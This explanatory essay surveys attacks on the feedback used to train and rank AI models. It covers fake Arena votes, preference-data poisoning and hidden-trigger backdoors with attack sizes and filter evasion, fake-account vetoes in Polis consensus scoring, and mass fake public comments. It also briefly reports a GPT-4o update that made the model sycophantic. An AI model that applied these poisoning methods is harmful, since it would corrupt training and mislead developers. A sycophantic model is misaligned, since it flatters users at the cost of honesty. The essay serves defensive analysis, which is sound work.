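Chatbot Arena had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users before Huang and colleagues approached its developers. During the collaboration, the developers began adding reCAPTCHA and logins. By 2026 the site, which had also been called LMArena, was named Arena and invited visitors to create free accounts. Accounts make it easier to link one person's votes, but they don't prevent that person from opening several. The site still calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula.

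The best-known public dispute about Arena's rankings concerns model developers rather than false votes. In 2025 The Decoder reported on a study, co-authored by Sara Hooker, which argued that Arena's procedures favoured large companies. One complaint was that developers could privately test several versions of a model before release and publish the luckiest result. This could happen even if every vote were sincere. Arena replied that the benefit was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would disappear as new votes came in.

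There is no publicly verified case of false votes changing Arena's ranking. In a January 2025 note in Huang and colleagues' paper, the site said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The statement offers limited reassurance because it is old, the site has an interest in appearing trustworthy, and the simulations suggest that a careful attacker could escape its checks. An anonymous person has claimed online to have rigged votes and won money by betting on the outcome. The site responded that attackers may not notice when it filters out their votes, which neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The automated votes that Zhao and colleagues cast are better documented, but all 100 were ties and the researchers were not trying to change the ranking.

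## Training experiments with dishonest feedback

False votes on a site such as Arena can also end up in training data. Researchers have poisoned preference datasets and trained models on them to find out how many false judgements it takes to change the resulting model. In some experiments a hundred or so false judgements had a clear effect, while in others thousands did little.

The effect of dishonest feedback depends heavily on what the attacker controls. A dishonest data vendor can write whole training pairs, including both answers. A dishonest rater can usually only pick the wrong one of two given answers, which amounts to flipping a label. A chatbot user can write any prompt and press a feedback button, but the model writes the answers.

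### Hidden triggers

Early experiments studied backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a secret word. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considered a dishonest rater who wants a model to obey harmful requests whenever the trigger is present. The rater writes harmful prompts that end with the trigger, then marks the more harmful of two answers as better. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took an Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the less harmful answer, added the trigger to some prompts and swapped their chosen and rejected answers.

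Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of about 42,500, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%, which means it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even when 10% of the data were false, so a routine test would have missed the problem.

Changing the language model itself took about ten times as many false labels. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the rater had to mislabel around 5% of the data, or about 2,100 comparisons, before the backdoor survived reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the reward model does the scoring, so the rater can't falsify any more labels. The 5% figure assumes that the developer reuses the rater's prompts at this stage. Fewer false labels were enough when training ran longer or the attack covered a single harmful topic.

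Five per cent is a realistic share for a small team. If Ouyang and colleagues' forty contractors split their work evenly, any two of them supplied five per cent. Rando and Tramèr mention that having one rater write the prompt and another judge the answers is a simple obstacle. In the Anthropic dataset, the same person did both.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker more control. They altered 3% of the preference pairs, adding a trigger to each prompt and using a language model to rewrite the preferred answer so that it mentioned a particular company, politician or political issue. They then trained 22 models by direct preference optimisation (DPO). They measured success by the increase in how often a model mentioned the target when the trigger was present. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points across models.

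Results also varied widely between targets within a single model. The attack made Llama-2-7b mention Tesla only 4 points more often, but Donald Trump 96 points more often. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 31 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 for the 14-billion model and 54 for the 32-billion model.

### An attack through the feedback button

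A chatbot user has less power than either of these attackers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT-led study, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could change a model with only prompts and ratings. Most of their results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, a freely available model with seven billion parameters. In the standard set-up, they trained it on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. Their main training method, KTO, uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual responses instead of comparisons between pairs.

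They first wrote the poisoned examples directly into the dataset to measure how much damage was possible. After training, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a short test of general ability fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference training here changed what the model presented as fact, although developers sometimes treat it as a way to adjust tone and style.

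An attacker who is only a user cannot write the model's answers, so they must first get the model to make the false claim. They ask it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then give a thumbs-up when it produces the false one. The choice is random because the attacker cannot reward a claim the model never makes, and rewarding one it always makes would teach it little. The prompt should also resemble the question the attacker cares about, so that the training carries over to that question.

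The ordinary user's attack had weaker and less consistent effects:

| Attacker | Target | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the data | False claims | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user | A fictional animal | 51–65% | Little effect |
| Ordinary user | False financial news | 80.7% | Little effect |
| Ordinary user | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

In the multiple-choice test, the model picked the false statement about the fictional animal 5% of the time before training. The simplest version of the attack raised this to 51%, which is what a model would score by guessing between two options, so the model may have become unsure of the answer without coming to accept the false one. Adding the target question to the prompt raised the figure to 65%, which is harder to explain by guessing. For the financial news, the model picked the false option 34% of the time before the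 attack.

In open answers about the animal and the news, the model mostly answered as it had before the attack. A much larger attack, which poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, produced the false claim in 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so training only had to make it more frequent, whereas the claim about the animal was new and contradicted what the model had learned. If they are right, a user is more likely to succeed in making an existing bad behaviour more common than in planting an invented fact.

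The attack was much weaker under DPO. The false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice trials (reported relative to the model before training) and in 5% of open answers. The researchers call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51–65%. The result shows that the weakness is not limited to KTO, but it gives no reason to think DPO is equally exposed.

The researchers also simulated the feedback logs rather than collecting feedback through a live chatbot. The prompts worked on GPT-5, a much stronger model, which produced the false statement 43% of the time, but the researchers did not train it on the results.

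### Learning a preference without acting on it

A more recent experiment suggests that even an attacker who writes whole pairs may achieve little under DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) mainly study poisoned data that also raise a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use the data. In an appendix, they tried the idea on preference data. They poisoned 10% of the pairs so that the chosen answer was negative about AI, while the rejected answer gave similar information without the negativity. Any prompt about AI served as the trigger.

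Before this training, both models were negative about AI in 1% of answers to new prompts on the subject. Afterwards, the rate was 30% for Pythia-2.8B and only 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models had nevertheless learned the poisoned comparisons almost perfectly. Pythia gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%.

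Wu and colleagues suggest this may happen because DPO rewards a model for the difference in probability between two answers and does not directly make the chosen one likely. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 in a million and the rejected answer 10 in a million. Training could cut these to 0.5 and 0.1 in a million. The chosen answer would then be five times as likely as the rejected one, matching the preference in the training data, but only half as likely as it was before training.

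The same effect may help explain the gap in *LLM Hypnosis* between multiple-choice trials, where the model only compares two statements, and open answers, where it has to produce one. It also suggests that poisoned example answers are more dangerous than poisoned comparisons. When Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate poisoned answers, the attacks succeeded 82–100% of the time with 2–10% of the data poisoned, though on different tasks and mostly different models.

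The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the 30% and 7% could change with a different random starting point. These figures are also not directly comparable to the 97% and 93% in *LLM Hypnosis*, because the two studies used different attack goals and training methods. Still, together they suggest that poisoning 10% of the data does not guarantee a successful attack.

### Whether the number or the share matters

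Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. This matters because a larger dataset makes an attack much harder if the attacker needs to supply 10% of it, but not if 100 examples are enough. In their financial news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones still led the model to choose the false option 73% of the time.

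*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical formulas for how many pairs an attacker must add to a dataset to force a chosen behaviour on a model. Some of these formulas grow in proportion to the number of honest pairs, but those are upper limits. They give a number of pairs that is certain to be enough, and a cleverer attacker might manage with fewer. They therefore don't prove that an attacker needs many poisoned pairs, although *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites them as proof of this.

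The analysis by Yang and colleagues suggests how the two views might fit together. They study an attacker who can only flip existing labels, in a simplified version of DPO where a model scores each answer by a weighted sum of numerical features. Each training pair moves the weights along v, the difference between the two answers' features. The pair contributes β(σ(z) − 1)v to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. Here z measures how strongly the model already favours the chosen answer, σ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Flipping the label changes the contribution to βσ(z)v, so a flip always shifts the gradient by βv, whatever the model has learned so far.

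The features are scaled so that v is never longer than 2, which means that one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips, where g† is the combined pull of the honest data, and of a penalty for leaving the starting point, on a model that already behaves as the attacker wants. If that pull has a size of 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. Even that may not be enough, because the attacker can only use pairs that are already in the dataset, and no combination of them may add up to the right direction.

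In this model, honestly rated pairs counteract an attack only if they bear on the behaviour in question. Ten thousand ratings of recipes and cover letters have almost no effect on what a model says about a fictional animal, so a hundred false ratings about that animal meet little opposition. Hillel and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way. Rare topics are likely to be the easiest targets, because an attacker who wants to change something that many people rate, such as how long answers should be, has to overcome all of those ratings. The proportion of false ratings then matters again, as in the earlier example, where it took 401 false votes to outvote 1,000 honest raters on a single pair.

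*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence based on the constant effect of a flip. Before training, the developer calculates how much flipping each pair's label would shift the gradient. The developer then drops the K pairs with the largest possible effect, or gives them less weight, where K is the greatest number of false labels it expects. The developer doesn't need to guess which labels are false. However, the pairs with the largest effect are those whose answers differ most, so the developer loses some of its most informative honest comparisons. A developer who expects up to 200 false labels among 2,000 would drop 200 pairs even if nobody had attacked. Dropping pairs helps most when the attacker concentrates on those with large effects. The paper's guarantees cover flipped labels but not newly written pairs.

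### RLHF compared with direct preference optimisation

The theory in *Policy Teaching* also compares the two main ways of training on preferences. It assumes a powerful attacker who knows everything about the training process and can write pairs with any difference in features. For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove that the number of pairs the attacker must add is at least roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\left(d - \delta\right)^2 - n$$

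where d is the distance between the model's starting weights and the weights the attacker wants, δ is how far the result may fall short, λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, and n is the number of honest pairs. With no honest data and a small δ, an attacker who wants to move the model twice as far needs about four times as many pairs.

They then compare this minimum with an upper limit on what the attacker needs against RLHF. DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the attacker's target gets further from the starting model, because DPO tends to keep the model closer to where it began. In theory, then, a drastic change would be easier to achieve by attacking RLHF, but DPO has no clear advantage when the attacker wants only a slight change.

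The comparison is less useful for large datasets, because the formula subtracts the number of honest pairs. If λ is 1 and d is 10, the attacker needs at least about 360 pairs when there are no honest data. With more than about 360 honest pairs, the minimum is negative, so the formula gives no useful lower bound. With 33,000 honest pairs, d would have to exceed about 96 for the minimum to be positive. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this condition but do not consider it restrictive, because an attacker's target usually differs greatly from the starting model.

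The experiments do not show whether RLHF or DPO resists the same attack better, because neither research team tested its attack on both methods. Rando and Tramèr attacked RLHF, and its reinforcement learning stage weakened their attack, which needed ten times as many false labels to affect the language model as to mislead the reward model. Wu and colleagues attacked DPO, which may have weakened their attack by focusing on the differences between the two responses in each pair.

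### User feedback in a deployed model

The clearest sign that user feedback can alter a commercial model comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The episode was not an attack, but the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with people. OpenAI said that it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback, and it listed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. Hillel and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the risks of learning from users.

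People tend to like agreeable answers, so a great many sincere ratings pushed the model in the same direction without any coordination. The episode shows that feedback can change a widely used model enough for the public to notice, but it is not evidence that a few hundred false ratings could do the same.

Whether attackers could get enough false ratings into a company's training data depends on steps that the experiments leave out. The researchers assumed that a fixed share of the training data would be false and that all of it would be used. A company can discard most of the feedback it receives, mix the rest with other data and cap how much any one rater contributes. If it trains on a random 1% of its users' ratings, after a filter that removes 95% of the false ones, an attacker would have to submit about 200,000 false ratings to get 100 into training. With a limit of ten ratings per account,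 that would take 20,000 accounts, which cost money to obtain, as they do on a public voting site. If the filter caught nothing, 1,000 accounts would be enough.

Filters may miss most poisoned data. Wu and colleagues tested a standard filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. When they set it to flag no more than 5% of honest examples, it caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned ones, because the model gave the poisoned text a higher probability on average than the honest text. They tested only the inputs in their benchmark data, such as questions, not preference pairs. The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* might be easier to find, since few honest users repeatedly ask a chatbot to choose at random between two statements and then rate the result. But an attacker could vary the wording, and in that paper's experiments doing so did not weaken the attack.

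The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had 13 billion or fewer. Fu and colleagues found no steady trend with size, so there is little basis for predicting whether a much larger commercial model would be easier or harder to change. The *LLM Hypnosis* scaling test used at most 10,000 honest examples, and a hundred false ratings might have less effect among millions. Hillel and colleagues have told major providers about the attack but cannot evaluate the safeguards that those companies keep private.

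## The record of public input exercises

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 members of the public how a model should behave, and the published accounts of these exercises describe no attack. Government consultations are open to far more people, and at least one has received millions of comments under false names.

### Who could take part

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, trained a model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted for. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and CIP turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a written list of principles for the model.

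The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. To take part under several identities, a person would have needed several PureSpectrum accounts, and the company would have had to select each one. The organisers knew participants only by a random ID, so they relied on PureSpectrum to ensure that each ID belonged to a different person, which is the kind of dependence on an outside authority that Douceur warned about.

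After receiving spammy contributions in pilot runs, the organisers added two screening questions. One asked which topics people had recently discussed with friends or family, and the other which topics they had read about in the news. Only people who chose generative AI both times could take part. The other options included TikTok, food and music, so the desired answer was not obvious, but someone who guessed it could pass by lying.

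The screening also made the sample less representative. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues expected little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but 42% had not, and many of the 58% had probably not both read about generative AI and discussed it. CIP calls the participants a representative group, while Anthropic's summary, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), calls them "roughly representative".

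### Proposals, votes and moderators

The participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan's government has used to consult the public on issues such as regulating Uber. People write short statements, and others vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on them. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each.

Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. This made spamming take more work, and the organisers found that it reduced duplicates and nonsense. It did not limit how many votes an account could cast. Polis normally lets people vote on as many statements as they like, so an account that voted on all 275 statements left after moderation would have cast about seven times as many votes as the average participant.

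The organisers had the most direct influence at this stage. They removed about three-quarters of the statements as duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Some removals required judgement, such as excluding "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Their main safeguard was to set the criteria in advance, based on existing guidelines for Polis.

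Huang, Siddarth and colleagues also wrote 21 seed statements to show the first participants what a suitable proposal looked like. Seven drew on Anthropic's own constitution. They think the seeds made little difference because participants added so many other statements, but at least five seeds are recognisable in the final principles, including four of the seven based on Anthropic's constitution. One of the four is a rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Participants may well have sincerely supported such rules, but they did not think of them unprompted.

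### How Polis measures consensus

Polis looks for statements that different groups support, whereas a simple majority vote would let a large group outvote a small one on every rule. According to Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) in *Polis*, the program finds these groups by first dropping anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements and placing the others on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. It then tries dividing them into two, three, four or five clusters and keeps the number that separates them best.

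For each group g and statement s, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees as

$$P(\text{agree} \mid g, s) = \frac{1 + N_{\text{agree}}(g,s)}{2 + N(g,s)}$$

where N(g,s) counts all the group's votes on the statement, including passes. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted and matter little once many people have. The group-aware consensus score multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

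$$C(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula ignores the size of each group, so a small group's opposition lowers the score as much as a large group's. Small and colleagues intend this to protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority.

The following illustration is invented and does not describe a real attack. Suppose two groups of 500 people vote on a statement, and 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with it. The table shows what happens if an attacker adds accounts that all disagree:

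| Votes on the statement | Agreement among all accounts | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest groups only | 85% | 0.72 |
| 100 false accounts, clustered as a third group | 77% | 0.007 |
| 100 false accounts, absorbed into one honest group | 77% | 0.60 |
| 10 false accounts, clustered as a third group | 84% | 0.06 |

A hundred false accounts lower overall agreement by only eight percentage points, but if they form a separate group, they reduce the consensus score by more than 99%. This amounts to a veto, because every group counts in the formula regardless of its size, and the formula cannot distinguish a group of real dissenters from one invented by a single person. The score falls just as far if the false accounts all pass instead of disagreeing.

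An attacker could not be sure that their accounts would form a separate group. The accounts would have to vote alike on many statements and differently from both honest groups, and even then ten accounts among a thousand might not form a cluster.

The formula protects much better against attempts to promote a rule. If 20% of each honest group and all 100 false accounts support a proposal, its score is only about 0.04, because low support in the honest groups keeps the score down. An attacker could still help a proposal indirectly by blocking others that rank above it. An organiser could reduce the false group's power by weighting groups by size, but a sincere minority of 100 would lose the same protection.

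False accounts could also affect which statements other people see. Standard Polis shows statements in a partly random order, with each one's chance of selection proportional to

$$\left[P(\text{agree})\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{pass})\bigr)\,(1+E)\,\bigl(1 + 2^{3-N/5}\bigr)\right]^2$$

Here the probabilities and the number of votes, N, cover all participants, and E measures how much the statement helps to separate them. The last factor favours new statements. If the first ten voters pass on a statement, its weight is less than one ten-thousandth of what it would be if they had all agreed, assuming the same E. A few accounts that vote early might therefore keep most people from seeing a proposal. A moderator could notice this by watching for new proposals with many early passes.

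### From votes to a trained model

The 2023 votes produced two opinion groups. The organisers ranked the statements by consensus score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement included scored about 0.723, so the honest statement in the illustration, at 0.72, would have been narrowly excluded.

Three people then independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. The organisers merged repetitions to avoid giving any idea extra weight, so an attacker would have gained little by submitting one idea in fifty forms. They also reworded each principle as an instruction, for example changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful".

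The researchers used constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers according to written principles and its choices serve as preference data. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The models scored almost identically on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test.

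These results do not show how much damage a single false principle could do. The researchers compared whole constitutions, did not directly measure whether a model followed each principle, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. An attacker also had little to gain, because the public model was an experiment and Anthropic trained its production model on its own constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report spam in the pilots and nonsense among the proposals, but no coordinated voting or false identities.

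### OpenAI's recruited reviewers

OpenAI gave participants less direct control in its later exercise. *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts. They explained their choices and scored criteria for judging the answers, but did not vote on rules.

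A language model ranked the same answers using the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. The researchers examined the largest disagreements for possible changes to the Model Spec. In one approach, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In another, a language model drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others.

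A coordinated group would have found this process hard to exploit. Its members would have had to be recruited and then get the right prompts, which OpenAI had chosen in advance. If they had managed both, their unusual rankings might have attracted the researchers' attention, because the researchers focused on the largest disagreements. But the internal reviewers could still have rejected the resulting proposal.

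The same discretion weakens the claim that the public decided anything. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that it did not check the final proposals with participants. It also lists concerns about the legitimacy of a process with so many automated parts.

OpenAI recruited more widely than Anthropic and CIP had. Its participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, but they all had to read English, which OpenAI recognises as a source of bias. OpenAI says that teams it had earlier funded to design public input processes also struggled to recruit people with poor internet access. In its 2025 account, OpenAI does not name the company or platform that supplied the participants, so outsiders cannot judge how well the supplier screened out duplicate accounts. Participants also had to write explanations, a task that tempts people to use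 chatbots.

Neither OpenAI nor Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report an attack. A few strategic participants could have gone unnoticed in either exercise, but neither account gives any reason to think they did.

### Millions of false comments

The clearest case of mass false participation is a 2017 consultation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. The FCC invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

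Two sources accounted for about nine-tenths of the fake comments the FCC received on net neutrality. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million. Another 7.7 million apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The industry's campaign used marketing firms that collect people's contact details. Some of these firms copied names they already had instead of asking people for their support. According to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021), three of them were responsible for more than 5.3 million fake comments and agreed to pay over $4.4 million, or about 83 cents per comment. Two of the firms had also done this in campaigns aimed at other agencies and officials.

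New York's Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The marketing firms may have behaved much like raters who invent answers to save effort, even though their clients wanted political influence. A developer that pays a contractor to find participants could face the same problem.

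The FCC repealed the rules, but the scale of the fraud does not show that it affected the decision. A regulator can judge 22 million comments by their arguments and ignore how many people made each one. But a Polis score depends on the number of votes, so false accounts could change it even if their views persuaded nobody.

### Recent campaigns and the role of AI

In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region rejected two rules that would have added fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the regulator usually receives only a handful of comments on an item.

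The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders to ask whether they had written or authorised the comments. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them. If those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised comments could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. People alarmed by a comment sent in their name may also have been more likely to reply. The regulator said it had too few responses to reach a definitive conclusion.

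It is also unclear how much AI contributed. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that AI did not write the letters and suggested that the three people might have forgotten sending them. He had earlier said that the campaign contacted more than half a million people. If 4% of them responded, they would produce 20,000 genuine comments, so the volume alone does not prove fraud. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes the whole campaign as a flood of fake comments, which is more than this evidence supports.

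The comments were only one source of pressure on the regulator. Its board voted 7–5 after a federal prosecutor threatened legal action and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the rules, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

The evidence of impersonation is somewhat stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters to the local air regulator on behalf of a business group. Ten residents denied sending the letters that carried their names. Their denials show that someone used at least some names without permission, but not that AI wrote the text. The oil company Chevron gave the business group about $150,000 during the quarter in which the group campaigned against the rules, but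 it is not known what the money paid for.

SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy in several American communities, but does not attribute them to AI.

An Irish case shows that AI-written text can cause problems even when the senders are genuine. In 2026 the Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals over requests to public bodies for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email, though it still accepts them by post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that staff had complained about long AI-written submissions with errors and irrelevant material. The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals. Each appeal costs €50, which probably discourages mass submissions. Staff also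 worried that requiring a web form could exclude people who are less comfortable with technology.

### Campaigning and impersonation

Organised campaigns are a normal part of public consultations. An oil company, a trade union or an environmental charity may pay staff to contact supporters, give them a model letter and urge them to send it. Some supporters may ask a chatbot to write the letter instead. Identical wording, outside funding and AI drafting do not make a supporter's view false if the supporter approved the message and agreed to send it.

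Impersonation is submitting a view in the name of a person who did not authorise it or does not exist. A regulator therefore learns more by asking the named senders whether they authorised the comments than by running the comments through an AI detector. If 5% of the comments were unauthorised, replies from 59 randomly chosen senders would give the regulator a 95% chance of finding at least one. In practice, many people would not reply, and a few would probably have forgotten what they sent.

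Honest campaigning can distort an exercise meant to measure public opinion. Suppose a hobby group persuades 500 members to vote sincerely, once each, on an open Polis page. They might form their own opinion group and block rules that most people want. Identity checks would not prevent this, because every voter is real. The organiser would have to control who is invited, or describe the result as the views of those who chose to take part.

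### What each defence costs

Both AI developers used recruited panels, which limit coordinated campaigns and false accounts but do not let people with a strong interest in the subject choose to take part. The results also depend on who joins, since panel members who match the population in age and income may still differ from it in their views. Panels vary in how well they exclude AI agents and other false respondents.

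Random selection from a list of addresses or residents makes infiltration even harder. Suppose an attacker controls 100 entries on a list of a million, and the organiser needs 1,000 participants. If everyone accepts, the attacker gets 0.1 places on average. If only one honest person in ten accepts, the organiser has to invite about 10,000 people, and an attacker who always accepts gets one place on average. Low response rates therefore help attackers, make the sample less representative, and increase the time and money spent on recruitment.

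An organiser could recover some openness by letting anyone propose a rule but allowing only the selected panel to vote. False accounts could then add to the moderators' workload, but they could not form an opinion group or veto anything.

Identity checks suit exercises in which anyone may vote. Checking a passport or other official document makes it harder to vote twice, but excludes people who lack the document and may deter those who don't want their name linked to an opinion on religion or politics. An organiser can have a separate company check the documents and pass on only a random ID, but participants must trust that company not to reveal who they are.

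Proof-of-personhood credentials aim to provide the same protection with less loss of privacy. An issuer first checks that someone is a real person who does not already have a credential, perhaps using an identity document or an eye scan. The person's device can then prove to a voting site that it holds a valid credential. The device also gives the site a code that stays the same on every visit but differs from the codes it gives to other sites. The site can therefore refuse a second vote without learning the person's name.

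These credentials have some of the same weaknesses as verified work accounts. People can sell or lend them, and a dishonest issuer could create as many as it liked. If credentials sold for $70, the price a seller first quoted AlgorithmWatch's reporters for a work account, 100 votes would cost $7,000. A credential also does not ensure that its holder votes sincerely or works without a chatbot. Requiring one excludes people who cannot or will not submit to the issuer's check.

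Publishing the data lets outsiders check the organisers as well as the voters. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues released anonymised data and the code they used to create the constitution, and OpenAI released its participants' responses. With the votes and the code, anyone can recalculate the consensus scores and see whether a small group determined the result. To judge the moderators, outsiders also need the statements they removed and their reasons for removing them.

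Votes alone may not reveal a few coordinated accounts. Suppose two honest people each vote on 38 of 275 statements, chosen at random, so that they have about five statements in common. If 80% of people agree with each statement and the rest disagree, the two will match on all five about one time in seven. A matching pair is therefore very weak evidence of coordination, although 100 accounts that always match would be conspicuous.

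Internet addresses and device records would be better evidence that one person ran several accounts, but publishing them would expose honest participants. Even a long list of votes on sensitive questions might identify someone whose opinions are already known. An organiser could give the full records to an independent auditor in confidence and publish only the anonymised votes, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

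## Theory of misreporting and robust aggregation

A participant in a public input exercise who uses a single account under their own name can still misstate their view to move the result. Payments for effort do little to deter this, so theorists have looked for ways to combine reports so that no one gains by lying. Some exist, but they either ignore how strongly people feel or rely on special assumptions, and most assume that each account belongs to a different person.

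### The average, the median and false accounts

Suppose five raters say how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideals are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and each wants the final setting to be as close to their own ideal as possible. If the developer uses the average, honest reports give 5. The rater whose ideal is 9 can raise this to 5.2 by reporting 10. The rater whose ideal is 6 has more room to exaggerate and could raise it to 5.8. If everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, the reports become 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The average happens to stay at 5, but the raters look more polarised than they are.

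The median of the honest reports is also 5, and it stays at 5 if the last rater reports 10. That rater can only move the median between 3 and 5, and an honest 9 already produces 5, the best of those results for them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain that strategyproof rules in general have this structure. The other participants' reports fix a menu of possible outcomes, and an honest report selects the rater's favourite outcome from it.

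The median even resists collusion, since no group of raters can coordinate their reports in a way that benefits all of them. But it does not resist extra accounts. The table shows what happens if the rater whose ideal is 9 adds false accounts that all report 10:

| False accounts | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 9 |

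Three false accounts move the median further than the average, and four give the attacker exactly the result they want. An attacker who buys existing accounts needs fewer. If they bought the accounts of the raters at 2 and 3 and reported 10 from both, the median would jump to 9.

With an even number of accounts, the developer also has to use one of the two middle reports instead of their average. Otherwise the rater at 9 could raise the result from 7.5 to 8 by reporting 10 on their own account too. If the developer always used the lower middle report, three false accounts would move the result only to 6.

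### Why the median is an exception

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that strategyproof voting, in which no voter can ever gain by misreporting, is usually impossible. If a strategyproof rule always picks a single winner, at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting between two options, which is strategyproof because a voter can misreport only by voting for the option they like less.

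Raters can't gain by misreporting under the median in this example because their preferences are restricted. Each rater has one ideal point and likes a setting less the further it is from that point in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Without this restriction, misreporting can pay off even under the median. For example, the last rater might want either full detail or almost none, so that 10 is best but 3 is better than 5. An honest report of 10 leaves the median at 5, while a report of 0 lowers it to 3, which this rater prefers.

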